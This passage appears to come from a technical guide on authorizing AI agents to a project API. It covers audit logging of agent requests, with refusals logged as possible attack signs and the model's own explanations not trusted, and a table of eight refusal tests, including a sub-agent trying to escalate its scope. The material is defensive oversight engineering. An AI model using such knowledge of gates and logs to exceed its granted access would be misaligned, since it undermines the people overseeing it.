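The agent's name comes from the token's actor claim. An investigator can now see that the task agent posted the comment, and can use the token ID to find its other requests. One of them read Lantern three seconds before the comment was posted. The approval number leads to the exact text Maya saw before approving the comment. The company can then establish that an agent wrote the comment and Maya approved it, perhaps without noticing the budget.

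The gate should also log refusals and which check failed, since refusals may be the only sign of an attack. The logged reason should come from the gate's code, not from the model's explanation of what it was doing. If an agent runs as several copies, the entry should also identify the copy.

The log should contain token IDs but never the tokens. Agents shouldn't be able to change or delete entries. The company has to limit who can read the log, since a detailed record of an agent's work reveals a lot about its user's day. The company should keep entries for longer than an intrusion is likely to go unnoticed, which can be months.

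Even a complete log entry is only as reliable as the token behind it. If the authorization server lets a client combine Maya's token with an unrelated agent's token, the gate will record that Maya delegated access to that agent when she did not.

### Eight requests the service must refuse

Before the project company lets agents in, it should run these tests. Each test starts with a request that succeeds, then changes one thing about it. Without that successful request, a gate that refused everything would pass.

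| Test | What the tester does | Required refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong audience | Sends the project API a token for the search server | 401 `invalid_token` |
| Expired token | Uses a token after its expiry time and the allowance for clock differences | 401 `invalid_token` |
| Missing scope | Tries to move a deadline without `projects:edit` | 403 `insufficient_scope` |
| Forbidden object | Uses Maya's agent to open the redundancy plan | 404, identical to the reply for a project that doesn't exist |
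| Unregistered client | Requests a token with a client ID that has no registration or metadata document | `invalid_client` from the authorization server |
| First-party token outside its ceiling | Tries to archive Harbour with a desktop application's token that wrongly contains `projects:archive` | 403 from the trust-level check |
| Revoked grant | Withdraws Maya's grant, then tries both the refresh token and the access token | `invalid_grant` for the refresh token, and 401 for the access token once the promised delay has passed |
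| Sub-agent asking for too much | Exchanges a parent's token without `projects:edit` for one that has it | `invalid_scope` from the authorization server |

Testing the first-party ceiling requires a token that a correct authorization server wouldn't issue. The company should create this token with a separate test key and make sure the live API doesn't trust that key.

The tester should measure how long a token keeps working after its grant is revoked. If the company promises that access ends within 30 seconds, a token that still works after 40 seconds is a failure, even if it stops working later.

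In the sub-agent test, the tester should request only the forbidden scope. If the tester also requests `projects:read`, the server may reasonably issue a read-only token. The tester should then try to edit with that token and expect a 403.

To pass a test, the service must return an error code, leave the project unchanged and log the right reason. The tester has to check the project itself because faulty code could archive it and then return 403. The tests need to cover every operation and every route to the data. The service's 13 original tools can be reached through the MCP server or directly through the API, so the missing-scope test alone takes 26 runs. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the API, the scopes or the authorization server.

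Passing shows that the service refused these requests on the day of the test, but not how the agent will use the access it has. *AI Identity* points out that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave.
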